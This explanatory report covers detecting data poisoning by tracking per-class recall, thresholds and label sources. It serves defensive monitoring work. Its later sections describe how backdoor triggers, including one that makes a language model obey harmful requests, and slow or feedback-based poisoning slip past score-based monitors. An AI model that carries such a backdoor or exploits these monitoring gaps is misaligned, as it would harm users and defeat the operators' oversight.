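# Detecting Data Poisoning by Monitoring Per-Class Performance: Thresholds, False Alarms and Distribution Shift

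## Data poisoning and the measurement of each class

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. It can make the model worse at its whole task or at a narrow part of it. One way to look for the damage is to continuously measure the model's performance on each category of input and raise an alarm when the score for any category falls too low.

The models discussed here are classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. A spam filter has two classes, while a system that sorts malware into families may have hundreds.

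### How corrupted data gets in

A classifier learns from labelled examples, which are inputs paired with their correct classes. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimise the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications and describes how engineers usually collect and clean data, train a model, test it, deploy it, and then monitor and maintain it. Maintenance often includes retraining the model on newer examples, because conditions have changed since the first ones were collected.

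Data poisoning affects a model by changing the loss that training minimises. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, write the honest training set as D and the attacker's additions as Dₚ, and the algorithm minimises the loss on both together. Because the procedure does not distinguish hostile examples from honest ones, the model fits both. Some attackers also control the labels and can attach wrong ones, which is called label flipping. Others control only the inputs and rely on someone else's labelling process to assign the labels.

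Getting examples into a training set can be easy, because large datasets come from many sources that nobody can fully vet. Jagielski and colleagues point to GPT-2 and Google's word-prediction models. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on web pages linked on Reddit, using only links that at least three users had interacted with. Google's models learn from data on Android phones. An attacker could contribute data to either with a handful of accounts or devices.

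Each retraining gives attackers another chance to poison a model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists three real incidents. In 2016, users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family so that the system would misclassify that family. The attackers relied on the fact that all three systems kept learning from what they received after release. The VirusTotal case is the closest to the subject of this report because the attack targeted a single category.

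Vassilev and colleagues also describe a less obvious route, poisoning the data used for retraining. Detectors that guard industrial plants often need retraining because the plant's normal signals drift over the years. An attacker can imitate faulty sensors while the new training data is being collected, and the retrained detector then accepts a real attack as normal.

### Four kinds of poisoning

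Researchers sort poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants to damage. Jagielski and colleagues measure this in two ways. Target damage is the harm to the model's performance on the inputs the attacker targets, and collateral damage is the harm to its performance on all other inputs.

An availability attack is meant to make a model perform worse overall. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early demonstration against spam filters, in which researchers created spam training examples containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat ordinary vocabulary as a sign of spam and blocked more legitimate messages.

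A targeted attack is meant to change the model's output on a few chosen inputs, such as one particular file, without changing its output on others. If the attacker controls the labels, the attack requires little more than inserting several examples that resemble the chosen input and are labeled with the wrong class.

A subpopulation attack is meant to make the model fail on one recognisable group of inputs, often part of a class. The failure extends to group members the attacker has never seen. Jagielski and colleagues introduced the idea as a middle case between targeted and availability attacks. *Fragile Giants* (2024) defines the attacker's goal as minimising accuracy inside the group without affecting predictions outside it.

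A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a feature chosen by the attacker. In the first example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

In every kind of attack except the availability attack, the attacker benefits from leaving most of the model's behaviour intact. An attacker who targets availability has no reason to preserve any of it. The effect on measured scores therefore differs between the four kinds.

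### Change without an attacker

Scores can also fall without any tampering, because of distribution shift. Distribution shift, or drift, is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides it into three forms. In the usual notation, x is an input, y is its correct class and p is probability.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes, but the correct class for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The brightness and contrast differ, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

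In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change, but the members of each class look the same as before. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of medical diagnosis, where diseases become more or less common over time but each disease still causes the same symptoms.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the relation of inputs to labels. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States, so the right name for the same drink depends on where the speaker lives. Concept shift can be impossible to see from inputs alone. If the words "cat" and "dog" swapped meanings overnight, the pictures would stay the same, and only fresh labels would show that the model was now wrong about all of them.

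Usage is not settled. Naveed and colleagues, for instance, apply "label drift" to changes in the model's predictions and not in the true classes.

### Recall and precision

A confusion matrix is a table that sets the model's predictions against the correct classes. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, works with a small one for two classes, x and y:

| | Truly x | Truly y |
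|---|---|---|
| Model predicts x | 15 | 5 |
| Model predicts y | 10 | 10 |

Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one specific kind of error. Some works swap the rows and columns.

Two scores for each class follow from the table. Let TPₖ (true positives) be the members of class k that the model correctly labels k, FNₖ (false negatives) the members of k that it labels as something else, and FPₖ (false positives) the inputs that it wrongly labels k. Then:

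Recall of class k = TPₖ / (TPₖ + FNₖ)

Precision of class k = TPₖ / (TPₖ + FPₖ)

A class's recall is the share of its members that the model labels correctly. Its precision is the share of inputs assigned to the class that belong to it. According to the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a model with low recall "misses many objects of the class", and one with low precision wrongly assigns many objects to it. In Opitz's table, class y has a recall of 10/15 (67%) and a precision of 10/20 (50%).

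Label shift can change a class's precision but not its recall. Suppose class y becomes twice as common while the model treats its members as before. The right-hand column doubles to 10 and 20. Recall for y is still 67% (20/30), but its precision rises from 50% to 67%, and the precision of x falls from 75% to 60%. Opitz proves the general result that recall does not depend on how common the classes are, while precision does. An operator who watches precision alone would therefore get alarms when only the mix of traffic had changed. Recall is the steadier basis for an alarm, although covariate shift and concept shift can still lower it.

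Precision is still useful for finding which class the misclassified inputs were assigned to. Suppose two classes have 1,000 members each, both with 92% recall and 92% precision, and poisoning makes the model misclassify 300 more members of the first class as the second. Recall for the first class drops to 62%. The second class keeps its recall, but its precision falls to 920/1,300, or about 71%. The two drops together show the direction of the error, and the matching cell of the confusion matrix shows how many inputs were misclassified that way.

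### Why overall accuracy hides the damage

Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the model labels correctly, is the most familiar score but a poor one for detecting data poisoning. It equals the average of the class recalls, weighted by how common each class is. When recall falls in one class, accuracy therefore falls by only that amount multiplied by the class's share of the inputs.

Suppose a model has 20 equally common classes, each with 92% recall, and an attack lowers recall on one class by 30 points, to 62%. Because that class makes up 5% of the inputs, overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points, from 92% to 90.5%. If the class instead made up 0.5% of the inputs, accuracy would fall by 0.15 points, to 91.85%.

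A loss that small is hard to distinguish from chance variation. When an operator estimates accuracy from 10,000 labelled inputs, random sampling alone typically moves the result by about 0.27 points in either direction, nearly twice the effect of the attack. Only about 50 of those inputs would belong to the rare class, so sampling would typically move its measured recall by about 4 points, but a 30-point fall is much larger than that.

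Macro recall, which averages the class recalls with equal weights, helps only in part. With 20 classes, it would fall by 1.5 points however rare the damaged class was, but with 1,000 classes it would fall by only 0.03 points. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for medical and other image analysis, warns that scores which summarise many classes may hide poor performance in individual ones. It advises measuring each class separately and reporting the whole confusion matrix where the number of classes is manageable.

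Such hidden losses also occur without an attacker. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) examines image classifiers trained with randomly cropped copies of the pictures, a common way to raise average accuracy. In the 50 classes that stronger cropping hurt most, accuracy fell by about 5% on the original labels, but by about 1% on corrected labels that allow several right answers per picture. Much of the measured loss therefore came from ambiguous labels. Per-class scores can reveal damage that an average hides, but they also magnify faults in the labels.

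The same dilution can occur within a class. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* that failures often occur in local subsets of the inputs and don't show up in global metrics. If a subpopulation attack hits a group that makes up a tenth of a class and lowers recall within the group by 60 points, recall for the class falls by only 6.

### The alarm rule

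A basic monitor measures recall for each class over a window, either a period of time or a set number of labelled examples, and raises an alarm if recall is below the threshold. OWASP's *General controls*, guidance from a software security nonprofit, recommends testing of this kind after each training or retraining, before each deployment and periodically in operation. It also recommends keeping the test examples separate from the training data, so that an attacker who reaches one does not automatically reach the other.

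Operators can define the threshold in three ways, and the choice decides which declines they will see.

An absolute floor is one fixed score, say 80% recall, that ties the alarm to the performance the application needs. IBM's *Quality evaluations*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring product, describes how the customer supplies labelled examples and sets acceptable limits for a model's standard metrics. A floor does not account for where a class started, so a class that falls from 92% to 81% raises no alarm, while a difficult class that has stayed at 78% since launch raises one in every window.

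The alternative is to measure the drop from a baseline. With a fixed baseline, the operator records each class's recall once, usually at release, and sets a limit perhaps 10 points below it. Easy classes therefore get higher limits than difficult ones. But if the first training set was already poisoned, the damage is part of the baseline and will never appear as a drop.

A moving baseline is the average of recent windows. It adapts to gradual change, so old, harmless shifts in the data do not keep setting off alarms, but it also adapts to gradual damage. Suppose recall falls by one point a week and the baseline is the average of the previous four weeks. The baseline is then always 2.5 points above the current score. Recall could fall from 92% to 62% over 30 weeks without reaching a 10-point limit, whereas a fixed baseline with the same limit would raise an alarm in week 11. A sudden fall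 to 62% would trigger an alarm, but after four weeks at that level the average would also be 62%, and the alarm would stop even though the damage remained.

An operator can run all three at once. The size of the permitted drop should depend on the consequences of errors and on the number of labelled examples for each class.

The NIST taxonomy gives some official support for this sort of monitoring. Vassilev and colleagues state that availability attacks are "usually detectable" through standard performance metrics such as precision, recall and accuracy, because they cause a large degradation. But they add that detecting an attack at the testing or deployment stage "may be less desirable" than preventing it during training, so many existing defences try to remove poisoned examples beforehand or to make the training algorithm resistant to them. One reason for this preference, according to OWASP's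 guidance, is that a check before release can keep a poisoned model from reaching users, whereas poison that enters during operation may be discovered only after the model has been in use for some time.

NIST's statement covers only the attacks that do the broadest harm, and Vassilev and colleagues put no figure on "large". They write that targeted poisoning, in which they include subpopulation attacks, is "notoriously challenging to defend against". Per-class measurement is an attempt to detect damage even when it lowers the score of only one class.

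Whatever the threshold, an operator who sees a low score for a class needs to determine whether performance really fell or the window happened to contain unusually many hard examples. If performance fell, the operator also needs to determine what caused the drop and whether it is large enough to matter to the people who rely on the model.

The cause is the hardest to establish, because a low recall looks the same whatever produced it. Leest and colleagues describe an online shop whose records show a sudden drop in visits from younger customers. A marketing campaign aimed at older people may have skewed the traffic for a time, in which case the right response is to wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger customers behave, which calls for retraining, or a fault in the data pipeline may have corrupted the records, which calls for repairing the pipeline. Poisoning is a further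 possibility, and it makes a wrong guess more harmful. IBM's documentation treats a decline in quality as a cue to retrain, which is sensible when the world has changed, but if the recent data is poisoned, retraining on it trains the model on the attacker's examples again. It is then safer to go back to an earlier version with known behaviour, one of the responses OWASP lists, and to search the training data for the source.

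## Which poisoning attacks lower a class's score

A poisoning attack lowers a class's score only if it makes the model misclassify inputs like those in the operator's test set. Some attacks cause hundreds of such errors in a single class, while others change the model's answer on one input that the operator never tests. The effect on a class's recall ranges from a 30-point drop to no measurable change.

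### Flipped labels

The clearest trace comes from an attacker who relabels training examples of one class as another. Take a model with three classes, A, B and C, and a test set with 1,000 labelled examples of each. Before the attack, the model labels 920 examples of each class correctly and splits its errors evenly:

| Before | Truly A | Truly B | Truly C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts A | 920 | 40 | 40 |
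| Model predicts B | 40 | 920 | 40 |
| Model predicts C | 40 | 40 | 920 |

Every class has 92% recall and 92% precision. The attacker then relabels some training examples of A as B, and the retrained model produces this table:

| After | Truly A | Truly B | Truly C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts A | 620 | 40 | 40 |
| Model predicts B | 340 | 920 | 40 |
| Model predicts C | 40 | 40 | 920 |

As in the earlier two-class example, A's recall has fallen to 62% and B's precision to about 71%. A's precision falls to 89%, because the model now assigns fewer inputs to A but just as many of them are wrong as before. B's recall and both scores for C stay at 92%.

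An operator who watched only precision would see a 21-point fall for B and a 3-point fall for A. B would look like the damaged class, although the model still recognises B's members as well as before. Recall alone would identify the right class but not show which class its members were being assigned to. That matters a great deal if A is a family of malware, because B could be another family of malware or the class of harmless files.

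Monitoring recall alone can also miss an attack that moves inputs from a common class to a rare one. Suppose B has only 100 test examples, the error rates are as before, and the attack makes the model assign 30 more of A's 1,000 examples to B. A's recall falls by 3 points, which is easy to overlook. B's precision falls from 53% to 46%, because 30 extra errors are a lot for such a small class.

### Attacks on the whole model

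If an availability attack lowers recall by about the same amount in every class, overall accuracy is a better signal than per-class recall because it is calculated from all the labelled examples. A 3-point drop is easy to detect in accuracy measured on 10,000 examples, but hard to distinguish from noise in a class with 100 examples, where chance typically moves recall by about 2.7 points.

How far the score falls depends partly on how much of the training data the attacker controls. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier availability attacks needed a large share, such as 10% or 20%. Attackers who cannot use wrong labels seem to do less damage. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) altered training pictures too slightly for a person to notice and left every label correct. Changes designed to cause errors in general raised the model's error rate by only a few percentage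 points.

Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, report much larger losses from small amounts of poison. One experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten equal-sized classes. They swapped 500 pictures between the cat and dog classes, flipped 5% of labels, and trained an image classifier on the result. Its accuracy was 65.1%, compared with 92.3% for a model trained on clean data. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.91 to 0.58 for cats and from 0.89 to 0.55 for dogs.

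Their other experiment used a million insurance claims and flipped 5% of the fraud labels. The fraud detector's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%, its recall for fraudulent claims from 88% to 47%, and its precision from 79% to 38%.

These results are weak evidence because the figures are inconsistent. Cats and dogs make up 20% of the test pictures, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by at most 20 points. The reported loss is 27 points, and F1 scores above 0.5 mean that the model still recognised many cats and dogs. More than half of the loss must therefore come from the other eight classes, and Kure and colleagues do not describe poisoning those.

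The fraud figures also conflict. The poisoned detector wrongly flagged 2.8% of legitimate claims, which, together with its precision and recall, implies an accuracy of about 95%, but the reported accuracy is 74.5%. The described workflow also flips the labels before splitting the data into training and test sets, so some wrong labels may have ended up in the test set and lowered the score by themselves. The results section contains no test of a defence to support the abstract's claim that the proposed defences restore 15–20% of accuracy on average.

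If the per-class fraud figures are right and the accuracy figures are wrong, the experiment shows that accuracy is a poor measure of performance on a rare class. By the same calculation, accuracy would have fallen only from about 99% to 95% while recall for fraud fell by 41 points. But an operator should not base a threshold on any of these numbers.

### Attacks on a group within a class

In a subpopulation attack, the attacker picks a group of similar inputs and adds mislabeled training examples that resemble them. Jagielski and colleagues tried defining groups by recorded features, such as a combination of education, race and gender, and by clustering inputs that a neural network represents similarly. The clusters were usually easier to damage.

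The table shows the results for large neural networks when the attacker added about one poisoned example for every honest training example in the group. The CIFAR-10 model sorted pictures into ten classes, the face model predicted gender, and the review model predicted whether a film review was positive.

| Data | Honest training examples | Poisoned examples added (average) | Rise in error inside the group | Rise in error elsewhere |
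|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 25,000 | 181 | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Faces | 7,000 | 38 | 38.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Film reviews | 12,500 | 136 | 12.9 points | 0.5 points |

Each row averages results for the five most affected groups, so it represents an attacker who chose especially vulnerable targets. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that vulnerability varied widely among groups in a census dataset, even under attacks stronger than simple label flipping.

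The CIFAR-10 result suggests what a monitor would record. The test set has 1,000 pictures per class, and Jagielski and colleagues used 100 clusters, so an average cluster has about 100 test pictures. If the cluster lies within one class, errors inside it lower that class's recall by about 6 points, and slight damage elsewhere lowers it by about one more. The total drop of about 7 points would be visible but would not reach a 10-point limit. Overall accuracy would fall by about 2 points, mostly because of damage outside the cluster.

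The smaller the group an attack targets, the less the attack lowers the class's score. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a class with 92% recall, and the model recognised its members as well as the others before the attack. If the poisoned model gets every member wrong, the class's recall falls by 5% of 92 points, or 4.6 points, to 87.4%. With a 10-point limit, even total failure on a group would raise an alarm only if the group made up at least about 11% of the class.

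Even a drop of a few points in recall can seriously harm the people in the group. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital model that starts to miss early lung cancers, mostly in certain demographic groups, after an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million. Nobody suspects an attack because the errors resemble known inequalities in health care. The review's estimate for the time needed to detect many such attacks is 6 to 12 months. Measuring recall separately for each patient group would make the drop much easier to see, if the hospital measured the right groups.

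Automatic defences do not remove the need for such measurements. Jagielski and colleagues tested several methods that search the training data for poison, with inconsistent results. One method found every poisoned example in the face data, but it also discarded a lot of clean data, removing 25.7% of the training set in total. The attack had raised the target group's error by 22.2 points before the clean-up, and the increase was still 18.8 points afterwards.

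They also prove that some learning algorithms are always vulnerable to poisoning. The theorem applies to algorithms that train on n examples from k separate groups and learn how to label each group only from that group's examples. For any such dataset, some attack that adds at most n/k examples leaves the algorithm with less than a 50% chance of returning the model it would have learned from clean data.

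When n training examples are divided into k groups, at least one group has no more than n/k examples. If the attacker adds an equal number of examples from that group with the opposite label, the algorithm cannot tell which of the two sets is honest. With 50,000 training examples and 1,000 groups, 50 additions could be enough.

The theorem covers only classifiers with two classes. Its assumption fits methods such as nearest neighbours, which label an input according to the most similar training examples, but it is less certain that the assumption fits neural networks. In the experiments, no group's accuracy fell to 0%, even with two poisoned examples for every clean one.

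The theorem also applies only to defences that use no human input. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that "a diverse, carefully annotated validation dataset" could reveal an attack that an algorithm cannot detect from the training data. The theorem does not cover a monitor with a trusted set, because people supply the correct labels for that set, but they must also know which groups to label.

### Single inputs and hidden triggers

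A targeted attack can succeed without changing any class's score, because the input it targets is usually not in the test set. If that input were one of 1,000 test examples of its class, misclassifying it would lower the class's recall by 0.1 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues demonstrated this in their main experiments, which aimed to make a classifier label one particular bird as a dog. They altered pictures of dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set, again without visible changes or wrong labels. When they altered 1% of the training set, 40–90% of attempts succeeded, depending on the type of model and the pair of classes.

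To see whether the attack could be detected, Huang and colleagues trained 72 models on clean data, 72 on data with 0.5% of the pictures altered and 72 on data with 5% altered. At 5%, nearly all the models mislabelled the bird. Yet the validation curves, which track accuracy on held-out pictures during training, looked the same in all three sets, levelling off at about 80%. The researchers concluded that nobody could detect the poisoning from these curves.

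But the curves show only overall accuracy. All the altered pictures were of dogs, so altering 5% of the training set meant altering half of the dog class. A 5-point fall in recall for dogs would have lowered accuracy by only half a point, which would be hard to see in such a plot. Per-class scores might have shown some damage at that level, but Huang and colleagues do not report them. Accuracy did fall noticeably when they altered 10% of the training set, which is every dog picture. The 2020 curves are therefore good evidence that overall accuracy misses targeted attacks, but weaker evidence about per-class recall when the attacker alters much of one class.

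Backdoors leave clean test scores unchanged because ordinary test examples do not contain the trigger, the feature chosen by the attacker. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) explain in *Pick your Poison* that an attacker wants the model to stay accurate on inputs without the trigger because high accuracy keeps the attack hidden and makes the operator more likely to deploy the model.

They also find that adding more poisoned examples makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. However, the detection methods they tested try to reconstruct the trigger, so this finding offers little help to an operator who only watches scores on clean inputs.

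Live traffic can contain the trigger once someone starts to use the backdoor, but the effect on a class's score may still be small. If 1% of a class's inputs carried the trigger and it always worked, a recall of 92% would fall by about 0.9 points. Backdoors triggered by an ordinary feature of the inputs are a partial exception, since they can change the error rates of whole classes.

### Categories for language models

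A language model has no fixed list of classes, but an operator can sort test questions into categories and score each category separately. The categories might be tasks (such as translation and arithmetic), topics (such as heart disease and tax law), or the languages people ask in. The counterpart of recall is the share of questions in a category that the model answers acceptably. Precision usually has no counterpart, because the model does not assign its inputs to the categories.

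Poisoning a large language model takes little data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which becomes an impractical amount for large models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that tested this assumption. The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

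The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The team also checked whether a backdoor changes ordinary test scores. They planted one in Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that it switched from English to German after the trigger. Its scores on eight standard benchmarks, including tests of science and common sense, moved by between −1.0 and +0.6 points. The largest change was on a logic test, where the team's own rerun of the clean model had already differed from the published score by 1.5 points, so a monitor could not have attributed the change to poisoning.

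Another experiment shows that a large drop can have an innocent cause. The team took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions and refuses harmful requests, and trained it further on 1,000 examples. In one version, 100 of the examples were poisoned and taught it to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The other version used only clean examples. The team then tested each model on 100 questions per benchmark:

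| Benchmark | Original model | After clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

The poisoned model obeyed 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and none without it. An operator who compared scores with the original model would have raised an alarm for both the poisoned and the clean version, though the clean one scored lower. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the training data, which contained only free-form answers, so the models had trouble replying with the letter of a multiple-choice option.

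Scores by category would probably not have revealed these backdoors. Pythia still wrote English when the trigger was absent, so its English score would have looked normal. Llama's score on harmful requests would have looked normal too. Finer categories do not help if no test question contains the trigger.

It is less clear how long such backdoors last. In the same study, 50 to 100 examples of corrective training greatly weakened a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and similar training almost removed the one in Pythia. Souly and colleagues note that others have found backdoors that survive further training in larger models, and leave the question open.

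A monitor has a better chance of detecting false information that works without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) inserted medical misinformation into The Pile, a popular collection of training text. A small amount was enough to make models give harmful medical answers, but the models kept their scores on standard medical benchmarks. The researchers compared medical concepts they had attacked with others they had left alone. The concepts ranged from common subjects such as depression and stroke to individual drug names.

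This resembles a subpopulation attack, because ordinary questions about an attacked concept are enough to expose the damage. A score for "medicine" would dilute the damage, just as recall for a whole class dilutes the failure of a small group. A score for the particular drug or disease should fall, but only if the test includes suitable questions and the grading penalises harmful advice. Alber and colleagues checked the models' answers more directly, by comparing them with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts.

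Benchmark scores do sometimes fall after poisoning. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (*Nature Communications*) reports tests of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, after further training on poisoned medical tasks. Its scores on three sets of medical questions mostly held steady, but one fell by 6.5 points. A monitor might flag a drop of that size, but clean training caused a much larger one in the Llama experiment.

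The table below compares the expected traces when all the poison is added in one round of training. An attacker who adds it gradually can spread the same drop in score over many measurement windows.

| Attack | Expected trace | Visible in overall accuracy? | Visible in per-class scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped from class A to class B | A loses recall and B loses precision | Only if A is a large share of the inputs | Yes |
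| Availability attack | Most or all classes lose recall | Yes, if the damage is large enough | Yes, but each class has more noise |
| Subpopulation attack | Recall falls sharply in one group and slightly in its class | Rarely | Yes for a large group; a small one needs its own score |
| Targeted attack | One or a few inputs change class | No | Usually not |
| Backdoor | No change unless the trigger is present | No | Usually not |
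| False information in a language model | Wrong or harmful answers on a narrow topic | Usually not | Only if a category covers that topic closely |

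## Where the correct answers come from

To compute recall, an operator must know which inputs truly belong to each class, but a deployed model's inputs usually have no labels. The operator can score the model on old labelled examples, pay experts to label new ones, wait for later events to reveal the correct answers, or rely on users' reports.

| Source | Cost | Delay | What it misses | Can an attacker alter it? |
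|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted set | Labelling once, then renewal | None after an update | Inputs unlike those in the set, and backdoor triggers | Not if people collect and label it separately from the training data |
| Expert labels on live traffic | Staff time or a fee for every label | As long as the experts take | Most members of rare classes, unless the operator looks for them | The inputs, by sending some; the labels, only by deceiving the experts |
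| Late outcomes | Matching each outcome to an earlier prediction | Until the event happens, which can take years | Cases that nobody follows up | Sometimes, for example with false fraud reports |
| User feedback | Very little | Short | Errors that users don't notice or report | Easily |

### Old examples and late outcomes

A trusted set gives the fastest answer because the operator can test each new version of the model on it before release. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview that draws on experience with Gmail, recommends a "golden dataset" of attacks and normal content that every new classifier must label accurately before launch. Because the inputs and labels stay fixed, the score can change only when the model is updated, which is also when poisoning takes effect.

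A fixed set becomes outdated for the same reason. A spam filter can lose 20 points of recall on this month's spam while its score on a set collected two years ago stays the same. After concept shift, some stored labels are wrong, so a model that has correctly learned the new meaning scores lower. The set also cannot reveal poisoning aimed at a kind of input that first appeared after collection.

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, advises hospitals to re-evaluate their tools at least once a year and describes doing so with updated local data. Attackers may have influenced the recent data, so people who had no part in preparing the training data should label the new examples.

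Later outcomes provide correct answers for current traffic, but they can arrive after much of the harm is done. A bank may learn of a fraudulent payment only when the customer complains. Brady and colleagues write that hospitals cannot measure sensitivity, the medical term for recall, in real time. They suggest comparing the model's output with the radiologist's final report where possible. For some outputs, such as risk scores, only long-term clinical data can show whether the model was right.

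The radiologist's report is not always correct. Brady and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system over one's own judgement. If a radiologist accepts the model's mistake, the report repeats it and the monitor counts the case as correct. Biopsies are more reliable, but doctors order them mainly when something looks suspicious. A cancer that both the model and the doctor missed leads to no biopsy, so the recall calculation omits it until it is found another way.

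### Feedback from attackers

User feedback is cheap and quick to collect, but attackers can submit it too. Bursztein describes spammers who tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". They made at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user can alter a language model that learns from feedback. The attacker prompts the model until it happens to produce the desired false answer, then upvotes that answer. Training on those votes can make the model repeat invented facts or write insecure code for every user.

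Feedback that poisoned a filter can also hide the damage if the operator uses it for monitoring. Suppose a poisoned filter catches 620 of 1,000 spam messages, and the attackers' accounts mark 300 of the 380 missed messages as "not spam". An operator who takes those reports as correct counts only 700 messages as spam and computes a recall of 620/700, or 89%, when the true recall is 62%.

Bursztein suggests limiting how many training examples any one user can contribute. This would also make a monitor harder to distort, although attackers can respond by opening more accounts.

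### Validation data from a poisoned source

The same problem arises when an operator sets aside part of the incoming training data as a test set. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn a series of tasks without keeping examples from earlier ones. Their main experiments used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The model first learned 50 classes, then five more tasks of 10 classes each.

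The attacker controlled the data for one task and applied ordinary distortions, such as blur, to its pictures but left the labels correct. The operator split that data into training and validation sets, so the validation pictures were distorted too. Validation accuracy looked reasonable, but accuracy on clean pictures of the same classes was much lower. With one common training method, final accuracy on the poisoned task was between 29% and 47%, depending on the attack, compared with 62% when all the data was clean.

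An operator would have had little reason to suspect the validation score, because the classes were new and had no earlier score to compare it with. The distortions also lowered accuracy on classes the attacker never touched. Accuracy over all 100 classes fell from 48.8% to between 39.1% and 43.2%. A trusted set covering the earlier classes could have revealed that loss, but Pawlak and colleagues assume the operator has kept no old data.

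One proposed detector needs no clean labels. It measures how strongly a new task changes the activity in the network's layers and compares this with the change caused by an early task that the operator assumes is clean. In a test where 8% of tasks were poisoned, it caught 80% of the attacks that distorted every class in a task, with an overall accuracy of 92.3%, and 60% of those that distorted half the classes, with an overall accuracy of 86.2%. This implies false alarms on roughly 7% and 12% of clean tasks. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been 92% accurate, so these results do not show that clean labels are unnecessary.

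### Deciding when to buy a label

Expert labels on live traffic describe current conditions and are hard to corrupt, but each one costs money. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), in *MLDEMON*, developed a policy for deciding when to buy them. In the version most relevant here, the operator wants to know whether accuracy, μ, is above a threshold, ρ. The policy tries to minimise a combined cost:

L = cQ + R

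Q is the share of inputs sent to an expert, c is the cost of a label, and R is the monitoring risk. In the simplest version, R is the share of the time that the estimated accuracy is on the wrong side of the threshold. Another version weights each mistake by the distance between the true accuracy and the threshold, so mistaking 79% for 81% adds little to R when the threshold is 80%.

MLDemon works in four steps:

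1. It computes an anomaly score for the recent inputs. In most of the experiments, a statistical test compared the model's confidence on the latest 75 inputs with its confidence on the previous 75.
2. It ranks the score against all earlier scores.
3. It buys labels more often when the score is unusually high. The budget sets the shortest gap between labels, and the tolerated risk sets the longest.
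4. It estimates accuracy from the n most recent labels.

The longest gap, measured in inputs, is

k = (m − √(ln(2/ε) / 2n)) / (½nΔ)

ε is the tolerated risk, and m is the larger of ε and the distance between the estimated accuracy and the threshold. Δ is the most that accuracy can change from one input to the next. The square root allows for chance error in n labels. If labels are k inputs apart, they are on average about nk/2 inputs old, so accuracy may have drifted by ½nkΔ since the expert supplied them. The formula gives the largest gap between labels for which the two errors add up to no more than m.

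For example, with n = 150, ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.0001, an estimate 20 points from the threshold allows a gap of about 13 inputs, and an estimate 30 points away allows about 27. The policy therefore uses fewer labels when the model is clearly good or clearly bad than when its estimated performance is close to the threshold.

Ginart and colleagues tested MLDemon on eight data streams, including spam, typing patterns, and face images in which masks became more common. They compared it with buying labels on a fixed schedule and with buying them only when the inputs looked unusual. MLDemon had the best trade-off between labels and risk in 19 of 24 comparisons, and in the other five its score was at most 22% worse than the best. When labels were scarce, its distance-weighted risk was about 25% lower than that of the policy triggered by unusual inputs.

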